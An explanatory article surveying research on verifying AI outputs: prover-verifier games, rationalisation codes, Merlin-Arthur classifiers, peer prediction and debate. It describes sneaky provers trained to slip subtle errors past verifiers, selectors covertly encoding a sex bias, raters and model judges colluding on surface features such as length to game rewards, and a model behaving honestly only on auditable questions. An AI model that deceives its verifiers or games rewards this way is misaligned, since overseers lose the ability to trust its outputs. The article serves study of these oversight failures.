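Precision normally means the share of accepted claims that are true. If half the claims are true, a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5, so the zeros can't be precision in that sense. They make sense as specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and Anil and colleagues use that word when they describe the same results. A specificity of zero means that the cooperative verifiers accepted every false claim.

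In the blue plus task, a cooperative prover and verifier could settle on a code where the prover points to a mostly blue patch for "yes" and a mostly red one for "no". Most images contain both kinds of patch, so a prover that always argues for "yes" only has to point to a blue one.

The scores for the game are best-case figures. On the blue plus task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the best of four random seeds, chosen by performance against the optimised messages. On the erasure channel, they trained until the frozen verifier's scores were perfect. So the game can produce a robust verifier, but these results don't measure how often it does. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that the verifier may accept false proofs that their attacks could not find.

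### Selected words as a code

Researchers had already met this problem in selective rationalisation, a method meant to reveal which words a text classifier relies on. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text, and a second, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Training rewards both for accuracy, in the hope that the selected words will be the reason for the classification.

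Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a way this can fail, which they call degeneration. Suppose the selector shows the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then classify every review correctly from the word's position, even if the word is "the". Degeneration can happen when the selector is capable enough to infer the label itself and nothing controls the words it leaves out.

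They also found signs of it in practice. On beer reviews that described the beer's appearance, one selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the two networks could use some colours to mean a positive review and others to mean a negative one. The predictor was right 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent for a classifier that read the whole review.

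In another experiment, they gave the selector a predicted label to work from. Accuracy rose from 82 to 87 per cent, but the explanations got worse, as the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked as relevant fell from 86 to 68 per cent.

Cleaning the data does not prevent this, as Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the selector shows one only when the review is positive. Then:

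- P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 0.5
- P(positive | the selector shows a full stop) = 1

The selector has created a correlation that was not in the data. In one experiment, the selector picked about 10 per cent of each review at random, and a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on whole reviews scored only 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment. But this selector had no incentive to encode the label, and the accuracy did not carry over to new reviews. The experiment mainly shows how easily a predictor can fit meaningless fragments.

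Another of their experiments is better evidence of a code. They trained an attacker to pick words from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. It usually succeeded against an ordinary predictor. A predictor that relied on real sentiment would be much harder to fool this way.

### Controlling the words left out

Yu and colleagues' cure, complement control, adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. If the selector has shown only the first or last word, the rest of the review still reveals the label. They therefore penalise the selector unless the leftover words are clearly less useful than the selected ones:

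- Penalty = max(loss from selected words − loss from leftover words + *h*, 0)

Yu and colleagues prove that the selector's total loss is lowest when the selected words are sufficient to predict the label, the leftover words are less informative than the selected ones by a set margin *h*, and the selection is short and made of few separate pieces.

Complement control worked well where degeneration had been worst, in the selector that knew the predicted label. That selector's agreement with human annotators rose from 68 per cent back to 86, while accuracy fell by only about one point. On reviews that discussed only appearance, a predictor correctly identified the label from the words that selector left out 85.8 per cent of the time without complement control and 73.6 per cent with it.

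Complement control works less well when a text repeats its clues, because a short selection can't include them all. On questions from AskUbuntu, a technical help forum, it lowered the score of the leftover words only from 49.3 to 48.4. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of informative words in the questions and partly to the training procedure they used.

### An adversary that can use the same code

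Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, instead add a second selector, Morgana, who picks features that lead the classifier, Arthur, to the wrong class. Arthur sees one feature of the input, such as part of an image, and either names a class or answers "don't know". The first selector, Merlin, picks features that help Arthur name the right class. Arthur does not know which selector sent the feature.

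Suppose the images show boats or islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island. But Morgana could then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to find features that distinguish boats from islands.

Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about Merlin's features. Take the feature Merlin picks from one input, and choose at random another input that contains it. Average precision is the probability that the two inputs belong to the same class. With two equally common classes, it is 0.5 for useless features and 1 for perfect ones, and the guarantee is:

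- Average precision ≥ 1 − *c* − *ks* / (1 − *c* + *ks*)

Here *c* is the completeness error, the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features. The soundness error, *s*, is the rate at which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Each is the rate for the class where it is higher. If both are 5 per cent, the guaranteed precision is 0.90 when *k* is 1, 0.71 when *k* is 6, and 0.44 when *k* is 20, which is lower than a useless feature's precision.

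*k* is large when Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding the features Merlin uses, or when the data has what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. In their example, one class contains six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. The other class contains six pictures, each of one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so none of them indicates the class. Merlin can still show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and this code fails only on the two group pictures out of 14. If Morgana is as capable as Merlin, *k* is 6 in this example.

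Complement control has the same weakness. Once the selector has removed the only fish from a picture, the third network has nothing left to use, so the selector is not penalised for choosing an uninformative fish.

A designer can measure both error rates on test data, but *k* is much harder to find. Wäldchen and colleagues show that *k* can't exceed the number of features in an input, but for an image, where features are sets of pixels, that number is astronomical. They assume that *k* is small in practice and conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover feature sets like the fish and the fruit. On pictures of handwritten digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, which is consistent with the assumption, and it was far below for very small features.

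They also tried to make Merlin hide a bias. Using census data, they trained Arthur to accept only men for a job, and penalised Merlin for showing the applicant's sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could discriminate by sex even though the explanation didn't mention it. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid it again, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped.

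This experiment excluded marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. When they were included, Merlin could use them to communicate sex. Morgana prevents a selector from inventing correlations, but not from using existing ones, so someone still has to look at the features and decide whether they are acceptable.

The guarantee also depends on Arthur judging each feature alone. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample for debate, where Arthur sees both sides' features together. Each input is a pair of numbers, and each number appears in one pair of each class, so no single number is informative. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur chooses the pair with the largest total that fits the numbers it has seen. If Morgana shows the larger number, that only confirms the pair. Arthur is always right, although neither side has shown an informative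 feature.

Liu, Niu and colleagues use their attacker in a similar way. They train the predictor to answer 50–50 on whatever words the attacker picks, which makes a code based on full stops useless. The attacker's success rate then fell to about 50 per cent, and the selected words matched human annotations better in all nine comparisons with the standard method on beer reviews. If positive phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, real sentiment words can remain useful after this training, because the predictor still gives them a probability of at least 0.75.

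Another option is to train the predictor separately, so that the two networks cannot develop a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a predictor to estimate the label from any subset of the input, then uses it to evaluate a selector's choices. If the choices are a private code, this predictor should do badly on them. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a code can pass the test. On film reviews, the paper encodes the label in ten words chosen for their statistical association with that label. The separate predictor scored 83.7 per cent on these words, too high for the test to flag them as a code.

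### Helpful and sneaky language models

A written solution can reveal its prover's role in many more ways than a pair of coordinates can. Kirchner and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024, when they trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems and used a smaller model as the verifier. A prompt assigned the prover a helpful or a sneaky role, and the sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer. Each training round produced a new verifier and then a new prover.

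They tried three rewards. In the formulas below, *V* is the verifier's score for a solution, and *V*′ is that score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

- Signed relative convincingness: if *V*′ is above 0, the reward is *V*′ for a solution that fits the role and −*V*′ for one that does not. Otherwise it is −1.
- Correctness-gated convincingness: the reward is *V* for a solution that fits the role and −2 for one that does not.
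- Iterative Goodharting: the reward is always *V*, and there are no roles. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.)

For example, suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions whose scores average 0.5. The last column shows what the same solutions would earn without roles.

| Solution | *V* | *V*′ | Signed | Correctness-gated | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
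| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues' theorem requires a reward that always gives more to a solution that fits the prover's role than to one that doesn't. The correctness-gated reward meets this requirement. The signed reward worked better even though it fails the requirement, because it gives an unconvincing correct solution less than a convincing incorrect one.

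Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the problem arose because the verifier learned to recognise the provers' styles. Under the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing, and they think the two roles settled into distinct styles. If 90 per cent of helpful solutions and 10 per cent of sneaky ones are correct, a verifier that recognises only the role is right 90 per cent of the time. Under the signed reward, a sneaky prover gains nothing by being wrong unless its solution is also more convincing than average, so it has more reason to write in a style the verifier already accepts.

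To test how distinct the styles were, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. They measured its success by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Under the signed reward, the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under the correctness-gated reward, the roles were easy to tell apart throughout.

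The verifiers' robustness followed the same pattern. Under the signed reward, sneaky provers needed more training in each successive round to fool the verifier. Under the correctness-gated reward, they needed less between rounds 1 and 3, and the trend reversed only from round 5. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the two rewards differ in other ways. Kirchner and colleagues also tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the signed reward and reused that mix for the correctness-gated reward, which they say may have put the correctness-gated reward at a disadvantage.

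Another of their tests used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, all from the helpful prover, so recognising the prover's role could not help the verifier. They checked whether the solution the verifier rated highest was correct. Verifiers from later rounds, tested on their own round's helpful prover, did better. New sneaky provers that shared no weights with a helpful one also took longer to fool them.

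The flaws in the solutions that fooled the verifiers also generally became subtler. One solution from early in round 1 discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives instead of working out how many glasses were left. One from round 3 calculated how much paint was needed for 1,150 square feet of wall, at 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so arrived at four gallons instead of three. Its reasoning was otherwise sound. But some solutions with glaring mistakes still fooled the verifiers, including another from round 3 that earned a high score even though it gave November only 11 days.

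The size of the verifier mattered as well. Kirchner and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in pretraining:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and solutions that were hard to follow |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | Similar training dynamics throughout the range |
| Equal | Strong provers, but solutions that were hard to follow and a verifier that did not become more robust |

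They suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while a sneaky prover may find it easier to predict the mistakes of a verifier as capable as itself. But they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case. If their explanation is right, a designer needs a verifier that is weaker than the prover but can still follow its solutions, and the right size may depend on how difficult the problems are.

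In iterative Goodharting, one prover with one goal writes all the solutions, so there are no separate roles to develop separate styles. It made the verifiers somewhat more robust, but Kirchner and colleagues found no significant change in how well people could judge the solutions. That comparison came from a small pilot study whose design they considered flawed.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old and one fairly easy set of problems, and replications are scarce. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers related evidence from newer models, though it prompts them instead of training them in a game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept them. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also instructed to keep up a convincing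 defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Training a prover against Haiku would be a harder test, since training could find weaknesses that prompting does not.

### The cost of checkable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy was high, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. With the signed reward, the helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But its accuracy was only about 60 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

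The evidence on human judges is stronger for helpful solutions than for sneaky ones. The main study collected nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, but it covered only helpful provers and the comparison models. The finding that people got worse at catching sneaky solutions comes from the pilot, in which ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

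Part of the tax may arise because the prover has to solve the problem and explain its solution in the same text. Steps that help a model find an answer may make a poor explanation. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested using one model to find the solution and another to turn it into something people can check.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, argues for a different one. The verifier judges whether each translation's answer is correct.

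The game needs a different definition of completeness. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the helpful prover has to solve every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the faithful translation whenever its answer is correct. They prove that a verifier-first equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold and the translator always keeps the solver's answer. If the solver is wrong, the translator should pass on the wrong answer and the verifier should reject it.

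Their experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems in grade-school maths, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Prover in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. A translator that copied the answer and wrote nonsense around it would have been just as accurate. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was becoming more robust. The faithful translations also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily. The experiment therefore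 shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but not that it makes solutions legible.

The 22.3 per cent probably overstates the legibility tax. The prover in the ordinary game had no space to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee say this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. A fairer comparison would give the prover that space. The ordinary game is the only part of the experiment that repeats Kirchner and colleagues' approach. Its result supports their finding that checkability can reduce accuracy, but gives little indication of how large the loss has to be.

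Decoupling might also make a tell less useful. If the solver is right about 57 per cent of the time, about 43 per cent of faithful translations have wrong answers, and a verifier that accepts everything in the faithful style will accept those too. It would still be right about 78 per cent of the time on an equal mix of faithful translations and sneaky ones with wrong answers, so the incentive to learn the style remains. A more accurate solver would strengthen that incentive, because fewer faithful translations would be wrong.

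## Judges rewarded for agreeing with one another

In the prover-verifier games, the designer knows the right answers to the training questions and uses them to reward the verifier. For harder questions, the right answers may be unknown or too expensive to find. Peer prediction can still reward raters, by comparing each rater's report with the others'. Economists and computer scientists developed it for people who review products, label images or grade one another's essays, and several groups now apply it to language models. An equilibrium is degenerate when the raters' reports don't depend on the property the designer asked about.

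### Paying for agreement

Suppose two raters judge whether solutions to a problem are correct. Half the solutions are correct, and each rater judges 80 per cent of all solutions accurately, with errors independent of the other's. The simplest scheme pays each rater 1 if their reports match and 0 if they differ. Honest raters match when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so each earns 0.68 on average.

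Honesty is an equilibrium, since a rater who always says "yes" matches an honest partner only half the time. But if both always say "yes", they match every time and earn 1, while a rater who switches to honesty earns only 0.5. This is also an equilibrium, and both raters prefer it to honesty. In the earlier babbling example, by contrast, both players would have earned more by communicating.

When most solutions are correct, honesty may not be an equilibrium. If 95 per cent are correct, an honest rater says "yes" to 77 per cent of all solutions. A partner who always says "yes" matches the honest rater 77 per cent of the time, while an honest partner matches only 68 per cent.

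Some developers train language models with a version of this scheme. The model answers each question several times and earns reward for every answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Training can also make a model's answers the same across questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. This is another form of the "always say yes" equilibrium, because a model that gives the same output to every question always agrees with itself.

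Of the models they first tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting. A general Llama model also improved after they trained it on worked reasoning, and improved more if they had first trained it on a large amount of mathematical text. A better starting model can therefore delay or prevent the collapse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other safeguards, such as intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

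### Subtracting agreement between different tasks

Raters who always say "yes" agree even when they are judging different solutions. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use this to tell empty agreement from informative agreement. They pay for agreement on a shared task and subtract agreement between one rater's report on a second task and the other rater's report on a third:

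- Payment = agreement on the same task − agreement on different tasks

Honest raters agree 68 per cent of the time when they rate the same solution and 50 per cent of the time when they rate different ones, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Raters who always say "yes" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and raters who each toss a coin earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. This holds even if the raters differ in accuracy or change strategy from task to task. Two raters who both reverse their reports also earn 0.18, so they would gain nothing from the coordination this requires.

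The correction removes the reward for constant reports but not the equilibrium. If one rater always says "yes", the other earns 0 whatever they report, so they have no reason to read the solutions carefully. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove this equilibrium by adding a small chance that the partner is a trusted rater who is right more than half the time. Honest reports then earn a positive reward on average, which is more than the 0 that constant reports still earn.

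The reward for honesty also shrinks when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95 per cent of the solutions are correct, honest raters agree 68 per cent of the time when they judge the same solution and 64.6 per cent of the time when they judge different ones. The reward for honesty is the difference, only 0.034. Honesty is an equilibrium here, unlike under plain agreement, but noise in training could easily hide such a small reward.

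With more than two possible reports, raters can sometimes gain by merging some of them. Suppose two raters each grade 30 essays and give ten low, ten medium and ten high grades. They agree on 16 essays, and on another eight, one says low and the other says medium. If they report honestly, they earn 16/30 − 1/3 = 0.2. If both report "low" whenever they think "medium", they agree on 24 essays and earn 24/30 − 5/9 = 0.244.

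*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) fixes this with a rule called correlated agreement. The rule treats two grades as a match if they occur together on the same essay more often than chance would predict. Low and medium do so in this example, so honest raters now earn 0.244, and merging the two grades neither raises nor lowers that amount. The rule therefore guarantees only that no strategy earns more than honesty and that honesty earns more than every strategy that ignores the essay.

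The condition under which Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule makes honesty the best strategy often fails in practice. In 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, raters who disagreed often chose neighbouring grades. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

### Features that are easier to see than the truth

Suppose half the solutions are long and half are short, and length has nothing to do with correctness. If both raters say "yes" to long solutions and "no" to short ones, their answers always match when they rate the same solution and match half the time when they rate different ones. They each earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 if both are honest. A rater who switches to honesty alone earns 0, so this is an equilibrium.

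Dasgupta and Ghosh hide the raters' identities from one another to prevent collusion. But these raters can coordinate without communicating if each expects the other to judge by length, a signal they don't have to arrange in advance. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a rater who makes no effort can only guess.

More accurate raters do not solve the problem. Suppose both raters report a yes-or-no property that holds half the time, and each identifies it with accuracy *a*. Each then receives a reward of (2*a* − 1)²/2, which is 0.18 at 80 per cent accuracy, 0.32 at 90 per cent and 0.5 at 100 per cent. The scheme therefore gives the highest reward for reporting whichever property the raters perceive most consistently, which is often a trivial one.

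Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no payment rule can avoid this in general if it uses only the raters' reports and needs no prior knowledge of how their observations are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish a pattern of reports based on quality from the same pattern based on length. If it pays more for one pattern than another, length produces the better-paid pattern in some possible world. If it pays the same for both patterns and judging quality takes effort, every rater prefers to report length.

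Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call "seemingly pervasive", and give a condition under which correlated agreement avoids it. Each property that raters could report has a total, which is the sum of how much more often than chance its positively correlated pairs of observations occur. Honest reporting is safe if the intended property has the highest total. The condition fails in the worked example, where the total is 0.18 for correctness and 0.5 for length. To check the condition in practice, a designer would have to think of every feature the raters might use.

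Shared errors are also the dangerous kind when a model trains on its own votes. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how mistaken rewards change the direction of a training update by comparing it with the direction under correct rewards. Their score is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if unrelated and negative if opposed.

| Share of rewards that are wrong | Errors at random | Errors that follow length |
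|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The errors in the last column came from marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. Errors that follow a common rule like this add up over a large batch of questions instead of canceling out as random errors do.

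On the five models they tested, majority voting's errors behaved like random errors, and the update pointed in the same direction as it did with correct answers. This helps explain why majority voting often works at first. But they followed training for only about 20 steps, whereas Rahman and colleagues' model collapsed after 500. Even in that time, training on correct answers helped more. On a set of 500 maths problems, the model's majority answer was right 74.7 per cent of the time before training, 77.2 per cent after training on its own votes and 84.5 per cent after training on correct answers.

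### Auditing some of the reports

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to compare some reports with a trusted evaluation. Suppose the designer audits each solution with probability *p* and scores the report by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using the truth in place of the partner's reports. An honest report matches the truth about the same solution 80 per cent of the time and the truth about a different one 50 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average.

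| What both raters do | Plain agreement | Agreement minus agreement on different tasks | Audited task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report length | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the designer pays for peer agreement on the solutions that are not audited, the average payments are:

- Honesty: 0.3*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*)
- Length: 0.5(1 − *p*)

Honesty earns a higher reward only if *p* is above about 0.52. Reporting length remains an equilibrium until *p* exceeds 0.625, because a rater who becomes honest alone loses 0.5 on every unaudited solution and gains 0.3 on every audited one.

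Suppose the designer drops peer prediction and pays a fixed amount for every unaudited report. That payment doesn't depend on what the raters do, so honesty pays better at any positive *p* if effort is free. If judging a solution carefully costs a rater 0.03, honesty pays better only when *p* exceeds 0.03/0.3, or 10 per cent. With peer prediction, *p* would have to exceed about 56 per cent.

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can make matters worse. They prove that auditing alone never requires more frequent audits than combining audits with any of the peer-prediction rules they knew of, provided the raters can all observe some evenly distributed surface feature without effort. For some of the rules, the proof also requires a symmetric scoring formula. Audits alone only have to make honesty worth an individual rater's effort, but when peer prediction is added, they must also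 outweigh the reward for agreeing with the others. The same group had already used such audits for peer grading in a large class over three years and reported that they worked well.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as wasteful, because a designer with a huge number of tasks can check only a tiny fraction of them. Much of the disagreement is about how much the designer can pay. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards are grades or points, which cost nothing. If the reward for an audited report is ten times as large, audits alone need to cover only 1 per cent of solutions in the example above, while the combined scheme needs to audit about 11 per cent. Rewards in AI training are also free, although large, rare rewards make training noisier.

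A more serious limit for AI training is that some questions can't be audited at all, and these are the ones for which designers most want peer prediction. A fixed reward for unaudited reports gives a model no training signal on them, so audits alone amount to ordinary training on the questions with known answers. If the model can tell which questions can't be audited, it can report length on those and be honest on the rest.

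Audits also need the subtraction. *PROVE* (2026) studies language-model agents that review a peer's work and earn 10 for a correct verdict. An agent with no evidence earns 10*p* on average by accepting the work and 10(1 − *p*) by rejecting it, where *p* is now the probability that the work is correct. Accepting everything is therefore better whenever the peer is right more than half the time. In the paper's environment, the peer was right 87 per cent of the time, and a penalty for harmful acceptances would have needed to exceed about 11 to change this. The required penalty grows without limit as the peer improves, so *PROVE* instead ties the reward to verified evidence. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, accepting everything would earn 0 however good the peer was.

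### Peer prediction with language models

Language models give human raters a new shared signal. If two crowd workers paste their tasks into the same chatbot, they may submit the same answers without looking at the tasks. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) address this by collecting a language model's labels and measuring how much workers agree beyond what those labels explain. They prove guarantees for a crowdsourcing model that includes this kind of collusion, and report that the method reliably detected low-effort cheating in real datasets.

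The same idea would solve the worked example if the designer calculated agreement on different tasks using only solutions of the same length. Raters who report length would then always agree on different tasks too, so they would earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest raters would still earn 0.18. But this works only for features the designer has identified in advance.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses several language models as the raters. It rewards them for agreeing in their judgements of another model's answers, and trains that model towards the majority judgement. If the judges came to agree by relying on a surface feature of the answers, the model they were judging would learn to produce that feature.

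Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small model, which they call the expert, to compare free-form answers. A participant earns a high score if seeing its answer helps the expert predict another participant's answer:

- Score = log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer)

In the worked example, with an expert that knows how the raters behave, honesty earns 0.066, constant reports earn 0 and reporting length earns 0.69. The logarithm makes reporting length earn about ten times as much as honesty, compared with about three times under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, but in their model a participant can only report or distort its own answer. They acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

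*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) has a similar gap. It scores responses by mutual information, the average of the score above, and relies on a theorem that distorting a signal cannot increase the information it carries about another signal. But switching to a different signal can increase that information, as the move from 0.066 to 0.69 shows. In the paper's experiments, these scores were moderately good at distinguishing pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one problematic response (AUC 0.64 to 0.77).

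Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Then they used an expert model with only 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive. Training the fine-tuned model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training it on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

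They take this as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. But they built all 120,000 training pairs in advance, so the model could not try new answers and discover which ones raised its score. The result shows that the score can pick out honest answers when three of four participants are honest.

The expert's predictions also have to match the participants' current behaviour. Suppose every participant began to answer "0" to every question. An expert that still predicted varied answers would give the first "0" a low probability and the second a much higher one, so constant reports would earn a positive score. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this by estimating chance agreement from the raters' own reports.

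The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert works better because it can't solve the question alone and has to rely on the participant's answer. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

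The experiments also varied the number of deceptive participants. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and results were mixed with three.

This is a limited test of collusion, because the deceptive participants were following a prompt and nothing rewarded them for coordinating. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and the expert had to predict the whole text, so participants could probably raise one another's scores by adopting the same phrasing or layout. To find out whether they would, a designer could train several participants on the score for many rounds, with new answers each round, and check whether their accuracy falls as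 their scores rise.

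## Arguments too long to check in debate

Unlike peer prediction, which rewards raters for agreeing even on something false, debate rewards each side for showing that the other is wrong. If two debaters settle on a false answer, either can win by switching to the true one and exposing the mistake. But the debater has to find the mistake first, and in a long enough argument both sides may be unable to.

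### The original game and its theorem

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, each of the two debaters chooses an answer to defend to a human judge. Both may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. This keeps debates short, because the two sides can go straight to the point they most disagree about.

Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support this with a theorem that replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle any question in NP after hearing a single statement. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially and both debaters play perfectly,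 it can settle any question in PSPACE.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 169. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice divides that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and doubling the range would add only one more round. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and test whether that number is prime.

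But Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half contains the error. The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so he can. For real debaters, the best counting method Irving and colleagues knew of takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits.

The theorem therefore shows that each of these questions has some judging procedure under which perfect play gives the right answer. It does not show that real debaters can play perfectly, that training would teach them to, or that people judge as well as the procedure does. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of bits of the debate the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the question's length, but it still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

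Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The debaters could see the whole image, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters picked. The honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the time when the liar could change its answer, and 88.9 per cent when the liar had to name its false digit at the start.

### What the human debates tested

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of debate with people at OpenAI in 2019. Two debaters who understood a tricky physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. In one problem, the judge had to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

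Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. So the researchers looked for the tricks that let the dishonest side win, changed the rules to stop them, and tried again. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a post from December 2020, list the results, including these:

| Dishonest debater's trick | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and each round examines one disputed claim |
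| Making true claims that mislead when combined | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what an ambiguous term means | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when it used the term |
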